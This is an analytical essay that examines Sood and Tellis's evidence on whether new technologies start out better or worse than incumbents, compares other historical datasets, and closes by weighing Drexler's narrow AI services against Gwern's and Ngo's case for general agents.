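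A new technology can also fall below the minimum performance that makes it useful at all. The coloured LEDs of the 1960s were useless for lighting rooms, regardless of how far they fell below that minimum.

It is hard to tell how often buyers in the seven markets already had enough performance on the primary dimension. Sood and Tellis report that in every case competition for mainstream customers continued on that dimension and performance kept improving substantially. This suggests that buyers still wanted more, but manufacturers can also keep improving a product after most customers stop noticing. Sales are better evidence. Sood and Stremersch found that statins sold more as their average measured effect on cholesterol increased, even after allowing for the companies' marketing. For doctors, at least, a stronger drug still made a difference.

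Thresholds also make it less important that a new technology starts out better than the old one. A purifier that gives 150 litres an hour is no more useful than the clay filter to a household that needs 40, and if it costs more, it is a worse buy. The 17 technologies that were better and more expensive at entry may have seemed a worse buy to many buyers for the same reason.

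## Do these samples represent new technologies in general?

Sood and Tellis could only record technologies that went on sale, and companies rarely sell a product unless they expect somebody to prefer it to what already exists. Their data therefore exclude some kinds of new technology, and the roughly even split between entry above and entry below the existing technology may not hold for all the technologies that laboratories produce.

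### What a technology needs before anyone will buy it

Suppose a buyer values a product at

$$V = a\,q_1 + b\,q_2 - p$$

where $q_1$ is its performance on the primary dimension, $q_2$ its performance on a secondary dimension and $p$ its price in dollars. The weights $a$ and $b$ are the amounts the buyer would pay for one more unit of each. Writing $\Delta$ for the new product's figure minus the old one's, the buyer prefers the new product if

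$$a\,\Delta q_1 + b\,\Delta q_2 > \Delta p$$

Suppose the clay filter in the water market purifies 80 litres an hour, costs $200 and scores 2 out of 10 for portability. A household would pay $5 for each extra litre an hour and $10 for each point of portability. A hiker would pay $4 and $30. By the formula, the clay filter is worth $220 more to the household than it costs, and $180 more to the hiker. A rival has to beat the clay filter's figure for at least one of these buyers.

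| Rival | Litres per hour | Portability | Price | Value to household | Value to hiker | Who switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | $250 | $70 | $50 | Nobody |
| B | 60 | 8 | $250 | $130 | $230 | Hiker |
| C | 60 | 2 | $80 | $240 | $220 | Both |
| D | 100 | 2 | $250 | $270 | $210 | Both |
| E | 100 | 2 | $350 | $170 | $110 | Nobody |

Rival A purifies less water than the clay filter, costs more and is no easier to carry. Changing the weights doesn't make it the better product, because no buyer pays extra for less water. Products like this never reach the market, so they are missing from the data. A new technology that starts out performing worse than the old one has to be cheaper, like C, or better at something else, like B.

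This limits what we can learn from Sood and Tellis's finding that new technologies almost always introduced a new dimension of performance. Of the 17 technologies that performed worse than the old one when they entered, 15 were also more expensive. If buyers had a free choice and knew what they were buying, these 15 could not have sold, and so would hardly have been in the sample, without some other advantage. The exceptions would be products that sold because the old one was scarce, like the wartime substitutes on Utterback and Acee's list.

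Rival E shows that buyers can also reject a better performer. It purifies more water than the clay filter, but not enough to justify paying an extra $150. Something similar happened to a flat television screen with a tiny electron source behind each pixel, which Canon and Toshiba developed in the 2000s. Their prototypes had an excellent picture, but LCD prices kept falling, and Canon gave up its plan to sell the sets in 2010. A technology like that is also missing from the records, for reasons other than poor performance.

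The condition for a first sale also affects when a company launches. Suppose engineers steadily improve a new purifier that will cost $250. If it scores 8 for portability, hikers will want it once it purifies more than 47.5 litres an hour. In a market without hikers, the company would have to wait for households, which would want it above 78 litres. If it is no more portable than the clay filter, households won't want it until it passes 90 litres, so it will enter above the clay filter. The engineers' progress is the same in all three cases. Performance at entry therefore partly reflects how easily the first buyers were satisfied, which may have little to do with how crude the technology was when it was invented.

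### The technologies that never went on sale

Sood and Tellis acknowledge that they observe only technologies that enter a market. For this reason, they compared simple percentages for their questions about entry instead of fitting a more elaborate statistical model. That is a sensible precaution, but it provides no information about the technologies that never entered a market.

A short calculation gives an idea of how much they could matter. Let $\pi$ be the share of all candidate technologies, sold or not, that perform worse than the dominant one when they are ready to be launched. Let $s_A$ be the chance that a better-performing candidate goes on sale, and $s_B$ the chance for a worse-performing one. With 17 entries below and 19 above, the best estimate is

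$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{17}{19} \times \frac{s_A}{s_B}$$

If better and worse technologies are equally likely to go on sale, 47 percent of candidates are worse, the same as in the sample. If the better ones are twice as likely to go on sale, 64 percent of candidates are worse. The share rises to 82 percent if they are five times as likely, and to 90 percent if they are ten times as likely.

Nobody has measured this ratio. It is probably above one, since better performance helps to sell a product, but expensive failures like rival E and a willingness to experiment pull it down. On his blog Digitopoly, the economist Joshua Gans argues that new companies can test a doubtful technology on the market more cheaply than established ones, which risk disappointing their existing customers. Some technologies may therefore go on sale before anyone knows whether buyers want them.

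Gans also writes that the vast majority of new technologies perform worse on key dimensions and will continue to do so. He gives no count to support this. His claim and an even split can still both be true if he means everything that engineers try, and if better performers are about ten times as likely to reach the market.

The 47 percent figure needs no correction for buyers or rival firms, because they encounter only technologies that have gone on sale. An investor looking at prototypes should probably expect more than 47 percent of them to perform worse than the technologies they challenge.

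### Seven markets, mostly electronics

Sood and Tellis describe lighting and data transfer as utilities, painkillers as pharmaceuticals, and the other four markets as consumer electronics. Those four markets contain 25 of the 36 technologies. The sample includes no vehicles, engines, building materials, crops, weapons, machine tools or software.

Electronics may well be unusual. Engineers can often shrink a component many times over, so a technology based on a new principle has a reasonable chance of starting out far ahead of the established one, as optical storage did. It is harder to imagine a new building material starting out with thirty times the strength of steel. But established electronic products also improve quickly, which makes them harder to beat. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

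The way Sood and Tellis chose their markets could also make the sample less representative. They required at least two technologies in each market, which would exclude any market where every challenger was too poor to sell. They also sought some overlap with earlier research, which may have favoured industries known for upheaval, since earlier researchers had tended to study those. Sood and Tellis cite the complaint of Peter Cohan, a critic of Christensen, that findings about disruptive technologies might not hold in a random sample, but they did not choose their own markets at random either.

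The sample also counts some technologies twice. Magnetic, optical and semiconductor storage appear under both computer memory and music recording, and Sood and Tellis measure them in megabytes per square inch in both. A compact disc stores data at much the same density whether it holds music or computer files. Removing the three music entries would leave 33 technologies, of which 14 to 17, or 42 to 52 percent, entered below. That hardly changes the overall share, but the sample contains fewer separate principles than it appears to.

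The result does not depend on lighting and painkillers, which Sood and Tellis left out of their 2005 article because reviewers had questioned the categories. Leaving them out of the larger study as well would remove five lighting technologies, three that entered below and two that entered above, and three painkillers whose labels can't be worked out from the published percentages. Of the remaining 28 technologies, between 11 and 14 entered below, or 39 to 50 percent.

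### Had enough time passed?

A technology introduced shortly before the records end has had little time to overtake its rivals. To see whether this distorted their results, Sood and Tellis compared technologies introduced before and after 1960, and found that the later ones had overtaken the dominant technology more often. They also argue that a shortage of time can't explain why so many technologies never got ahead, because the later group had at least 40 years to do so.

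That argument is backwards, because a technology introduced after 1960 had at most about 45 years before the records end, around 2005, and usually far fewer. Sood and colleagues give entry years for 16 such technologies in the five markets that both studies cover. Only two, copper and aluminium data cables (1962) and LEDs (1965), had been on sale for 40 years by 2005. Half entered in 1982 or later, so they had at most 23 years. LEDs took the lead after the records ended, and others may have too.

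So the division at 1960 is good evidence that crossings have not become rarer, but poor evidence about how many technologies will eventually get ahead. This limitation doesn't affect the question of how technologies start, because a technology's position at entry is fixed on the day it goes on sale.

### Compared with what?

Sood and Tellis compare each newcomer with the technology that performs best at the time. They also define a "highest-share technology", the one with the largest sales, but use it only to decide whether a market leader has lost its place. They ran five robustness checks, on such things as overlapping variables and printer resolution per dollar, but none changes the technology they compare a newcomer with at entry.

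In lighting, the result depends heavily on which existing technology the new one is compared with. Ordinary bulbs dominated sales for most of the twentieth century, while other lamps produced more light per watt. The microwave lamp that Philips introduced around 1990 gave about 70 lumens per watt. It started out behind the efficiency leader, low-pressure sodium lamps, which were more than twice as efficient. But it was at least four times as efficient as the bulbs most people were using.

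The incandescent bulb's label also depends on which older technology it is compared with. It started out worse than the carbon arc, which Edison Tech Center's *Arc Lamps* describes as the first commercially successful electric lamp. But small oil and gas burners still dominated indoor lighting, according to Lamptech, and the bulb was far more efficient than a gas flame.

If Sood and Tellis had compared each lamp with the type most people used, only one of the five, the LED, would have started out worse, instead of three. The total for the whole sample would fall from 17 to 15. The same comparison in the other markets might lower it further, because the best seller can't perform better than the best performer and often performs worse. The best performer is the right rival for a study of how far technology has advanced, but when people ask whether a new product is worse than "the old one",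 they usually mean something closer to the best seller.

### Errors in the labels and dates

Sood and Tellis classify the incandescent bulb as starting out below a rival technology, but they do not name the rival. It may have been the open-air arc lamp. It may instead have been a discharge lamp, because their method excludes any early years when a market had only one technology. Under that rule, their lighting record would begin in 1908, when a discharge lamp joined the bulb on their list, and the bulb was the less efficient of the two. If they used that comparison, "below" here means that an established technology was worse than its first challenger, which is the reverse of its meaning everywhere else.

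The conflicting dates for gas discharge and microwave lamps are less worrying than they look, because the 2010 working paper seems to have shifted them by one place. It gives gas discharge the year that belongs to arc discharge, and microwave lamps the year that belongs to gas discharge. Sood and Tellis label the microwave lamp, which gave 70 lumens per watt, as entering below. That label is correct for 1989, the date in the 2012 article, but not for 1932, when the first Philips sodium lamp gave 49 and the microwave lamp would have beaten every rival. Their underlying data were therefore probably right.

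If the mistake was in the data after all, the microwave lamp would move from the group of technologies introduced before 1960 to the group introduced later. The share that overtook the dominant technology would then rise from 44 to 47 percent among the earlier technologies and fall from 67 to 63 percent among the later ones. Whether LEDs entered in 1965 or 1971 affects neither the grouping nor the label.

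The working paper's appendix contains some other errors. It swaps the mechanisms of two types of painkiller, saying that opioids block the enzymes responsible for inflammation and that anti-inflammatory drugs imitate the body's own painkillers. One of its charts plots the efficacy of acupuncture, which is not among the 36 technologies. The discussion of printers counts the pen plotter among the four that started out worse per dollar, but the accompanying table lists thermal printing instead. None of these errors changes the count of 17 and 19, and authors often correct such errors before a journal publishes the final version.

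Deciding where one technology ends and another begins is harder. Once the two swapped descriptions are corrected, anti-inflammatory drugs and acetaminophen (paracetamol) both act on the same enzymes, so it is debatable whether they rest on different scientific principles. The paper also lists a display called ELD, normally short for electroluminescent display, but describes it as switching liquid crystals between reflecting and not reflecting light. That description fits liquid crystal on silicon, which is on the 2012 list. Liquid crystal on silicon and an ordinary LCD both control light with liquid crystals, so a stricter reader might count them as one technology. With only 36 cases, a few decisions like these could move the share entering below by several percentage points in either direction.

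### Is a technology the right thing to count?

Christensen's defenders also object that disruption theory is about how companies compete, and a scientific principle has no customers, profit margins or strategy. This more basic objection would remain even if every label were correct. Christensen wrote in 2006 that he had made a mistake in calling the phenomenon disruptive technology, because the established firm's difficulty lies in its business model. In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), Christensen, Michael Raynor and Rory McDonald added that a disruptive company has to start with either the least demanding customers or people who were not buying at all. They concluded that Uber did not qualify, because it started in San Francisco with people who already took taxis.

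A study that gives each technology one label at entry cannot record that the same technology may be sustaining for some firms and disruptive for others. Christensen and colleagues, for example, call the internet a sustaining innovation for catalogue retailers, which already took orders at a distance and could use it to do so more profitably, but a disruptive one for shops, whose costs and routines depended on selling in person.

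Sood and Tellis's method also leaves out the case on which Christensen based the theory, successive generations of disk drives, each smaller than the last. All of them store data magnetically, so by Sood and Tellis's definition they are one technology, which entered the market decades before the first upheaval he described. Sood and Tellis also measure each technology by its best product, which excludes the smaller drives. In 1980, Seagate introduced a 5.25-inch drive for small computers that held 5 megabytes, when IBM's new 3380 held about 2.5 gigabytes. A record of the best magnetic storage that year would follow drives like IBM's and leave out Seagate's.

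Sood and Tellis track only whole technologies, partly because there are hundreds of design and component improvements within them. They acknowledge that such improvements, and new business models, may also be disruptive.

But counting individual products would not show that new technologies usually start out worse. Most new products of any kind are worse than the best one available because companies sell cheap models as well as expensive ones. A count would therefore place nearly all new products below the best one and reveal almost nothing about new technologies. Sood and Tellis chose a sensible unit for comparing new scientific principles with old ones at first sale, but the defenders have the stronger argument about when an established company should fear a small one.

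The critics reply that the theory has become circular, so evidence can't refute it. Sood and Tellis criticise its circular definitions, which they attribute in the working paper to the use of one word for both a cause, the disruptive technology, and its effect, the disruption. They quote Kostoff, Boylan and Simons, who wrote in 2004 that such technologies can be recognised as disruptive "only in hindsight". If analysts call a technology disruptive because it brought down a market leader, its success can't also be evidence that disruptive technologies bring down market leaders.

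Christensen and colleagues recount how researchers revised the theory as exceptions appeared, and this history gives the critics some support. Researchers added new-market disruption as a category after finding entrants that sold to entirely new customers. When a few established companies survived disruptions that should have ruined them, including a newspaper that kept its lead in the move from print to digital, researchers traced their survival to separate business units that were free to work differently. Christensen and colleagues regard such revision as the normal way to improve a theory, and it can be, but each revision also makes it easier to explain a failed prediction afterwards.

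The label can depend on the company without being circular, because an analyst can write down in advance which company is under threat, how it makes its money and which customers the newcomer will serve first, then wait to see what happens. Raynor's test on the Intel ventures came close to this, because the researchers classified each venture before they knew its fate. Much of the other evidence relies on hindsight. Even the study of speech recognition that Gans describes on Digitopoly, which covers almost six decades of the industry, identified disruptive technologies afterwards, by checking which had started behind and then improved quickly. That is a fair way to study how companies respond to such technologies, but it can't show how many of the technologies that start behind will become disruptive, because those that stayed behind could not receive the label.

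## Do other collections of technologies show the same pattern?

Nobody seems to have repeated Sood and Tellis's count in a new set of markets. Other researchers have collected cases of new products and technologies, but usually to answer other questions, and none of them included every technology ever sold in a market. For this question, how researchers chose their cases matters more than how many they collected. Someone who looks for breakthroughs will find newcomers that started out ahead, while starting from Christensen's examples will mostly turn up newcomers that started out behind.

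### Which customers buy first

In 2008 Glen Schmidt and Cheryl Druehl proposed sorting new products by the customers they win first. In high-end encroachment, a new product first takes the buyers who pay most for the old one, then moves down the market. In low-end encroachment, it starts with the least demanding buyers, or with people who weren't buying at all, then moves up. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Sneaky Disruption High and Low* (2008) uses a new Pentium chip as a high-end example. A teaching case, *Case Article—Seagate–Quantum*, uses a new, smaller disk drive as a low-end one.

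The framework rests on a simple model of what buyers will pay. *High-end Encroachment Patterns of New Products* (van der Rhee, Schmidt and Van Orden, 2012) uses this model to distinguish several kinds of high-end encroachment. A reservation price is the most a buyer would pay for a product. In the model, buyers are ordered from the one who would pay most for the old product ($x = 0$) to the one who would pay least ($x = 1$), and reservation prices fall in a straight line. Each buyer chooses the product priced further below their reservation price for it, or buys nothing if neither is worth its price.

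An imaginary clay water filter costs $200 and has reservation prices of $300 - 200x$ dollars, so it sells to the top half of the market. A premium rival has reservation prices of $400 - 360x$ dollars, and a plain one has $180 - 60x$ dollars.

| Rival | Price | Buyers it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $280 | The top 12.5 percent |
| Premium | $240 | The top 37.5 percent |
| Premium | $220 | The top half, which is the clay filter's whole market |
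| Plain | $130 | Those between 36 and 83 percent of the way down |
| Plain | $100 | Everyone except the top 14 percent |
| Plain | $80 | Everyone |

As their prices fall, both rivals eventually take all the clay filter's customers, but one starts with the buyers who pay most and the other with those who pay least. The slope of each rival's line determines where it starts. The premium rival's line is steeper than the clay filter's, so its advantage is greatest among the buyers who pay most.

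It is tempting to equate high-end encroachment with entry above, and low-end encroachment with entry below. The model doesn't support that. Suppose the buyer at position $x$ would pay $a_0 - a_1x$ for each unit of performance on the primary dimension and $b_0 - b_1x$ for each unit on a secondary one. If $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_2$ are the new product's advantages on the two dimensions, its line is steeper than the old product's when

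$$a_1\,\Delta q_1 + b_1\,\Delta q_2 > 0$$

This can hold even when $\Delta q_1$ is negative, as long as high-end buyers care enough about the new attribute. For example, Kodak's first digital camera sold to press photographers despite its poorer pictures.

The iPhone is also hard to classify. Van der Rhee and colleagues treat it as high-end encroachment that opens a new market, and its launch price was high, though Apple cut it by a third after 68 days. But the first iPhone had a slower mobile internet connection than some phones already on sale, such as Nokia's N95. Whether it entered above or below existing phones depends on whether the primary dimension for a smartphone in 2007 was connection speed or ease of use, and calling it high-end encroachment doesn't answer that question. Their other case, Tesla's electric car, was expensive and accelerated quickly, but a petrol car could go further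 and refuel in minutes.

Low-end encroachment needn't involve a cheap product either. *The encroachment framework 1* (Van der Rhee and Schmidt, 2014) lists six types of new product, three for each end of the market. One low-end type starts in a "detached market", among people whose needs are very different from those of existing customers. Early mobile phones arguably did this when they challenged landlines. They cost thousands of dollars and had poor sound, but they sold to people who needed to make calls away from a desk. Households with a good line at home were the last to give it up.

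A 2011 study by Joseph Van Orden, Bo van der Rhee and Schmidt comes closest to a count. It applied the framework to a decade of "best products", chosen from award winners. For the reason just given, the share of winners at each end of the market is not the rate at which new technologies enter above or below existing ones. The sample is also selective, because judges give awards to products they admire and are unlikely to choose a crude newcomer with a promising future. Many award winners are also improved versions of existing technologies, which Sood and Tellis would not count as new technologies at all.

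### Energy transitions in Britain

The economic historian Roger Fouquet's collection covers a much longer period. *The Slow Search for Solutions* (Fouquet, 2010) reviews how Britain changed its sources of heat, power, transport and light between 1500 and 1920. In most cases, the new source that succeeded provided the same service with better or additional characteristics, such as being cleaner, easier to use or more flexible. A later summary, *Lessons from energy history for climate policy* (Fouquet, 2015), adds that the service often cost more at first when it came from the new source. Some customers paid the higher price, which kept the technology going while engineers refined it and its costs fell.

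That resembles Sood and Tellis's finding that new technologies nearly always cost more. But they compared the prices of products, while Fouquet compares the cost of a unit of service, such as a given amount of light. If cost per unit of service is the measure of performance, a new technology that provides a more expensive service starts out worse, however clean or convenient it is. His cases therefore support the suspicion that many technologies that are better on some attribute at first are also worse value for money at first.

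The individual transitions varied more than the summary suggests. The examples below draw on *Insights & Questions from Past UK Energy Transitions* (2010), a set of lecture slides by Peter Pearson, who worked with Fouquet on much of the price data.

| Newcomer | Rival | Cost of the service at first | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | Wood and charcoal | Lower | Dirtier smoke |
| Steam engine | Water wheel | Higher | Didn't need a river |
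| Gas light in cotton mills | Candles and oil lamps | Lower | Safer |
| Electric light | Gas light | Higher | Cleaner |

Coal is quite a good example of the cheap, inferior newcomer that was rare in Sood and Tellis's markets. It made an unpleasant fire in a house without a proper chimney, and its sulphur spoiled iron until ironmakers learned to bake the coal into coke. But wood was becoming scarce around London, and by 1650 coal supplied as much of Britain's energy as wood did. Gas light, by contrast, started out cheaper and less likely to cause a fire than the lighting it challenged, at least in large mills that ran into the evening.

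Steam power started far behind on cost and took more than a century to catch up. In 1727 a steam pump burned 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. By 1852 this had fallen to 2 pounds, an average improvement of about 2.5 percent a year. The early engines pumped water out of mines, many of them coal mines, where fuel was close to free. Others lifted water back up to turn a water wheel, so for a while steam supplemented water power. According to Pearson, British mining and manufacturing had only 2,200 engines by 1800, and steam did not match water's share of power until about 1830.

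Electric light shows how much the answer can depend on whether the buyer pays for energy or for light. If $p_e$ and $p_g$ are the prices of a unit of energy from electricity and gas, and $\eta_e$ and $\eta_g$ are the amounts of light that each unit gives, electric light is cheaper when

$$\frac{p_e}{p_g} < \frac{\eta_e}{\eta_g}$$

At the beginning of the twentieth century, electric lamps turned energy into light about six times as efficiently as gas lamps, so consumers moved to electric light as the price of electricity fell below six times that of gas. They then paid more on average for each unit of energy, but their light cost less.

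Gas light also kept getting cheaper. Fouquet puts the price of a million lumen-hours of gas light at £2,700 in 1830 and £40 in 1920, in 2000 prices. Gas lamps became almost seven times as efficient over roughly that period, largely because of the Welsbach mantle, a fabric mesh that glows brightly in a flame. Cheaper gas accounts for the remaining factor of ten. Electric light was slow to match the cost of gas between 1880 and 1920, and it did not take over most of the lighting market until the middle of the twentieth century.

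Fouquet's collection includes only successes. It leaves out, for example, the subsidised petrol made from coal that British companies sold in the 1920s and 1930s, which was expensive and never replaced ordinary petrol. New technologies that offer nothing better are the most likely to fail, so the "majority" with better or extra characteristics is probably larger than it would be among all the energy technologies that anyone tried to sell. Fouquet's majority also mixes primary and secondary dimensions. A fuel that is cleaner but gives less heat for the money would count towards it, and also towards the technologies that Sood and Tellis record as starting below the existing one.

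The collection does show clearly how long a new technology can stay in use because of its extra features. The diffusion phase took nearly fifty years on average, and the whole process from innovation onwards took more than a hundred. *Historical energy transitions* (Fouquet, 2016) gives thirty years for the fastest transition in a single sector. Even so, a full transition happened only once the price of the service had fallen far enough.

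### Searches for large jumps

In a 1986 study of cement, airlines and minicomputers, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson looked for moments when an industry's best performance jumped, the opposite of a slow, crude beginning. They measured the daily output of the largest cement kiln, the annual seat-miles of the most capable airliner and the processor speed of the fastest minicomputer. They found eight such jumps, not counting the founding of each industry.

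All eight started out ahead because the definition requires it. The definition, quoted in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005), is an advance so large that "no increase in scale, efficiency, or design can make older technologies competitive". This is a reasonable way to find events that might disrupt an industry, as Tushman and Anderson wanted to do, but it provides no evidence about how technologies usually begin.

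The rule also dates a technology from the version that made the leap, rather than from its first version. One of the airline breakthroughs was the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958. With about 140 seats and a speed of about 570 miles an hour, it offered about 80,000 seat-miles an hour. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952. It had 36 seats and flew at about 460 miles an hour, which gave it less than 17,000 seat-miles an hour. Lockheed's propeller-driven Super Constellation could carry around 90 people at 300 miles an hour, or about 27,000 seat-miles an hour. By Tushman and Anderson's measure, then, jet airliners started out below propeller airliners and moved above them with the 707. The early Comet was not in their data because no American airline flew it.

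The best product available is also better than what most people buy. Anderson and Tushman found in their later study that the design that became an industry's standard lagged behind the industry's technical frontier, and that sales peaked only after the standard had emerged. A leap in the performance of the largest kiln is therefore weak evidence of how well a typical cement company's kiln performed ten years later.

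A firm whose new technology starts far ahead may still not profit from it. Rothaermel and Hill give the example of EMI, which invented the CAT scanner but lost the market to General Electric, which already had a good reputation with hospitals for quality and service. In the four industries they studied, incumbents as a group did better after a breakthrough if selling the new technology required specialised assets of this kind, and worse if anyone could buy the assets needed.

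#### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, made a broader search, which it summarised in 2020. It examined 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which superconductors work, and looked for progress that arrived much sooner than the trend implied. For a trend that grows at a steady rate $g$, the size of a jump in years is

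$$D = \frac{\ln(P_{new}/P_{trend})}{g}$$

where $P_{new}$ is the new record and $P_{trend}$ is the performance that the old trend predicted for that date. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years, and called those of more than a hundred years large. It found ten events that clearly produced a large jump on at least one measure, and 53 with smaller or less certain ones. Twelve of the 38 trends contained a large jump, but the researchers had favoured trends in which they expected to find some, so they regarded this as at best an upper limit for trends in general.

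The rarity of large jumps is consistent with the finding that half of new technologies start out ahead. Jumps are measured in years ahead of the trend, which depends heavily on how fast the old technology was improving. If performance grows by 2 percent a year, a newcomer that triples it is about 55 years ahead. The optical disc's thirtyfold lead over the hard disk put it only about 12 years ahead, because hard disks were improving so quickly. The biggest lead at entry in the lighting, storage and display records would barely have made AI Impacts' list, and a newcomer that started out 20 percent ahead in a fast-moving market would have fallen far short.

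Some of the large jumps involved no new technology in Sood and Tellis's sense. The *Great Eastern* of 1858 was an enormous steamship, and the George Washington Bridge was a suspension bridge with nearly twice the span of any before it. Other jumps came well after the new technology first appeared. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, took about 16 hours, while a fast liner took most of a week. Aeroplanes had existed since 1903, but they could not appear on a chart of Atlantic crossing times until one could make the crossing. A search for large jumps therefore misses the years when a technology is too poor to do the job.

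The choice of measure matters as much here as it did for lamps and printers. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, produced one of the ten large jumps, since a message no longer had to wait for a ship. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to the American president took about 16 hours to send. At that rate, the cable could have carried around 1,500 words in the ten days or so that a steamer took to cross, about as many as in a few letters, while the steamer carried sacks of letters. The cable therefore started out far better than the steamer for one urgent message but far worse for the mail as a whole. It also stopped working within weeks.

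AI Impacts reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons. The first ones were about seven thousand years ahead of the trend for explosives in energy per kilogram, but it found no clear advance in energy per dollar.

### Long records and disruption cases

Some datasets follow performance or cost over many decades without selecting for dramatic events. Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, for example, traced more than a century of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information. They found fairly steady exponential growth that continued as one kind of device replaced another. If the best available performance improves that smoothly, new technologies that set records don't usually beat the previous records by enormous margins.

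But a record of the best performance available each year is misleading about how technologies start out. A technology appears in the record only once it becomes the best, so nearly every technology seems to start out better than its rivals. A chart of the most efficient lamp in each year would show low-pressure sodium for most of the twentieth century and then the LED, leaving out the decades when LEDs were far less efficient. To compare technologies at launch, Koh and Magee's data would need each technology's launch date and its performance that year, along with the performance of its rivals. Adding these looks feasible for data storage.

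In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues compared forecasting methods using the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, many of them chemicals. Their dataset has more cases than Sood and Tellis's study but is less suitable for this question, because each record follows one product on its own, often from some years after its launch, and most of the products have no rival in the dataset. A chemical's falling cost can't show whether it was better or worse than what its buyers used before.

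*How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a survey of experts on 77 of the cases that Christensen and his co-authors used to illustrate disruption. The researchers asked whether incumbents had been improving their products along a sustaining path, had overshot what customers needed, had been capable of responding, and had floundered as a result. Only seven cases had all four elements.

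This is a serious problem for disruption theory, but it doesn't show how the products performed at entry, which was not one of the four elements. A case could fail on one of those elements even if the newcomer started out much worse than the incumbent's product. If anything, these 77 should be weighted heavily towards products that started out worse, since the theory describes innovations that begin that way. No other collection here was selected in a way that clearly favours such products.

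### The collections compared

These results can't be meaningfully averaged, because Tushman and Anderson's figure is true by definition, Fouquet's majority covers extra features as well as better performance, and AI Impacts counted trends and events rather than technologies. The table's last column gives the likely effect of each selection rule on the share of newcomers that enter above. For Sood and Tellis, that effect is relative to all technologies ready for sale, including those no company launched.

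| Collection | How cases got in | Cases | Share entering above | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sood and Tellis, larger study | Every technology sold in seven chosen markets | 36 technologies | 53 percent | Somewhat upward |
| Van Orden and colleagues | Award-winning products | A decade of "best products" | Not comparable; sorted by first customers | Upward |
| Fouquet | Completed British energy transitions, 1500–1920 | Transitions in heat, power, transport and light | Not comparable; a majority had better or extra features | Probably upward |
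| Tushman and Anderson | Largest leaps in three industries | 8 breakthroughs | 100 percent, by definition | Strongly upward |
| AI Impacts | Trends thought likely to contain jumps | 38 trends, with 10 large jumps | Not measured | Strongly upward |
| Koh and Magee | Best performance over time | Over a century of information technology | Not measured | Upward, if read from the frontier alone |
| Nagy and colleagues | Available cost and production records | 62 technologies | Not measured | Unclear |
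| MIT Sloan Management Review | Published examples of disruption | 77 cases | Not measured | Downward |

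## Which is the newcomer in AI, the narrow service or the general agent?

None of those collections compares narrow AI services with general agents. Eric Drexler, an engineer known mainly for his work on nanotechnology, made the best-known case for expecting AI to arrive as services. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observed that the AI then in use consisted mostly of separate systems for jobs such as translation, image recognition and internet search. He expected many more such services to appear, including some that coordinate other services and some that develop new ones. Together, he thought, they could eventually do anything people hoped to get from a single general agent.

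Drexler did not expect the services to be inferior. He thought they would match or beat an agent, and his critics mostly disputed that.

### What Drexler and his critics said about performance

Part of Drexler's argument is true by definition. If the services are comprehensive, they cover every task, so an agent has nothing to add. That describes a finished collection of services, so it implies nothing about how good an early service will be.

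Drexler's argument about training is more useful here. A driving system that learns only from roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds, so it would do better to use a model of children's behaviour from a component with wider experience. Drexler concluded that developers get the best broad systems by combining components that each learned one thing in depth. He also cited a translation system in which a managing network sends fragments of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts specialised during training without developers assigning their specialities, and the design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. The example is good evidence for division of labour, but because all the experts were part of one product, it is weak evidence that separately sold services would beat a general model, which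 can divide labour internally.

Drexler also contrasted services with an unusual kind of agent, one that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals. He counted stable, task-focused agents as services. A general agent that a company rents by the hour to write software doesn't fit neatly into either category.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, makes nearly the opposite case. A tool AI only supplies information, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent AI acts. Gwern argues that agents will win on speed, because the person becomes the bottleneck. If people account for a share $h$ of the time a job takes, and AI does the rest $k$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

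$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

With $h = 0.5$, even infinitely fast AI only doubles the speed. Gwern adds that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system learns more efficiently when it can choose which data to study or how long to think. An agent can always decline to act and do what the tool would have done, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting helps. Gwern expects users to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse.

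The argument about declining to act applies to the best system anyone could build. The first agent on sale may be much worse than that, just as a technology with great potential can start out worse than its rival.

A bigger difficulty is that the distinction between tools and agents differs from the one between narrow and general systems. Several of Gwern's examples are narrow agents. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learned which recommendations to make. Trading algorithms buy and sell without waiting for anyone. By around 2007, chess programs had improved so much that their human partners were losing games for them by making mistakes. These are reasons to let a system act, but a chess program that picks its own moves can still only play chess. Conversely, a general chatbot that only answers questions is a tool. The distinction between tools and agents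 has also blurred. Gwern notes in a later addition to the essay that GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only to predict text, was surprisingly good at imitating agents.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, but he had doubts about combining those services. Many tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. His example was writing the comments themselves, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind throughout. He also thought that if many services need the same faculties, building those faculties once, in one system, is more efficient.

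As a made-up example, suppose a narrow service gets a step right 99 percent of the time and a general agent 97 percent. Suppose also that 3 percent of handoffs between services lose something the next service needs. A job of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability $0.99^n \times 0.97^{n-1}$ for the services and $0.97^n$ for the agent.

| Steps in the job | Chain of services | General agent |
|---|---|---|
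| 1 | 99% | 97% |
| 3 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 69% | 74% |
| 20 | 46% | 54% |

The narrow services do each step better than the general agent, but they do worse on any job longer than three steps. Drexler could therefore be right about individual tasks and Ngo about longer jobs. Neither of them measured how much is lost at each handoff between services.

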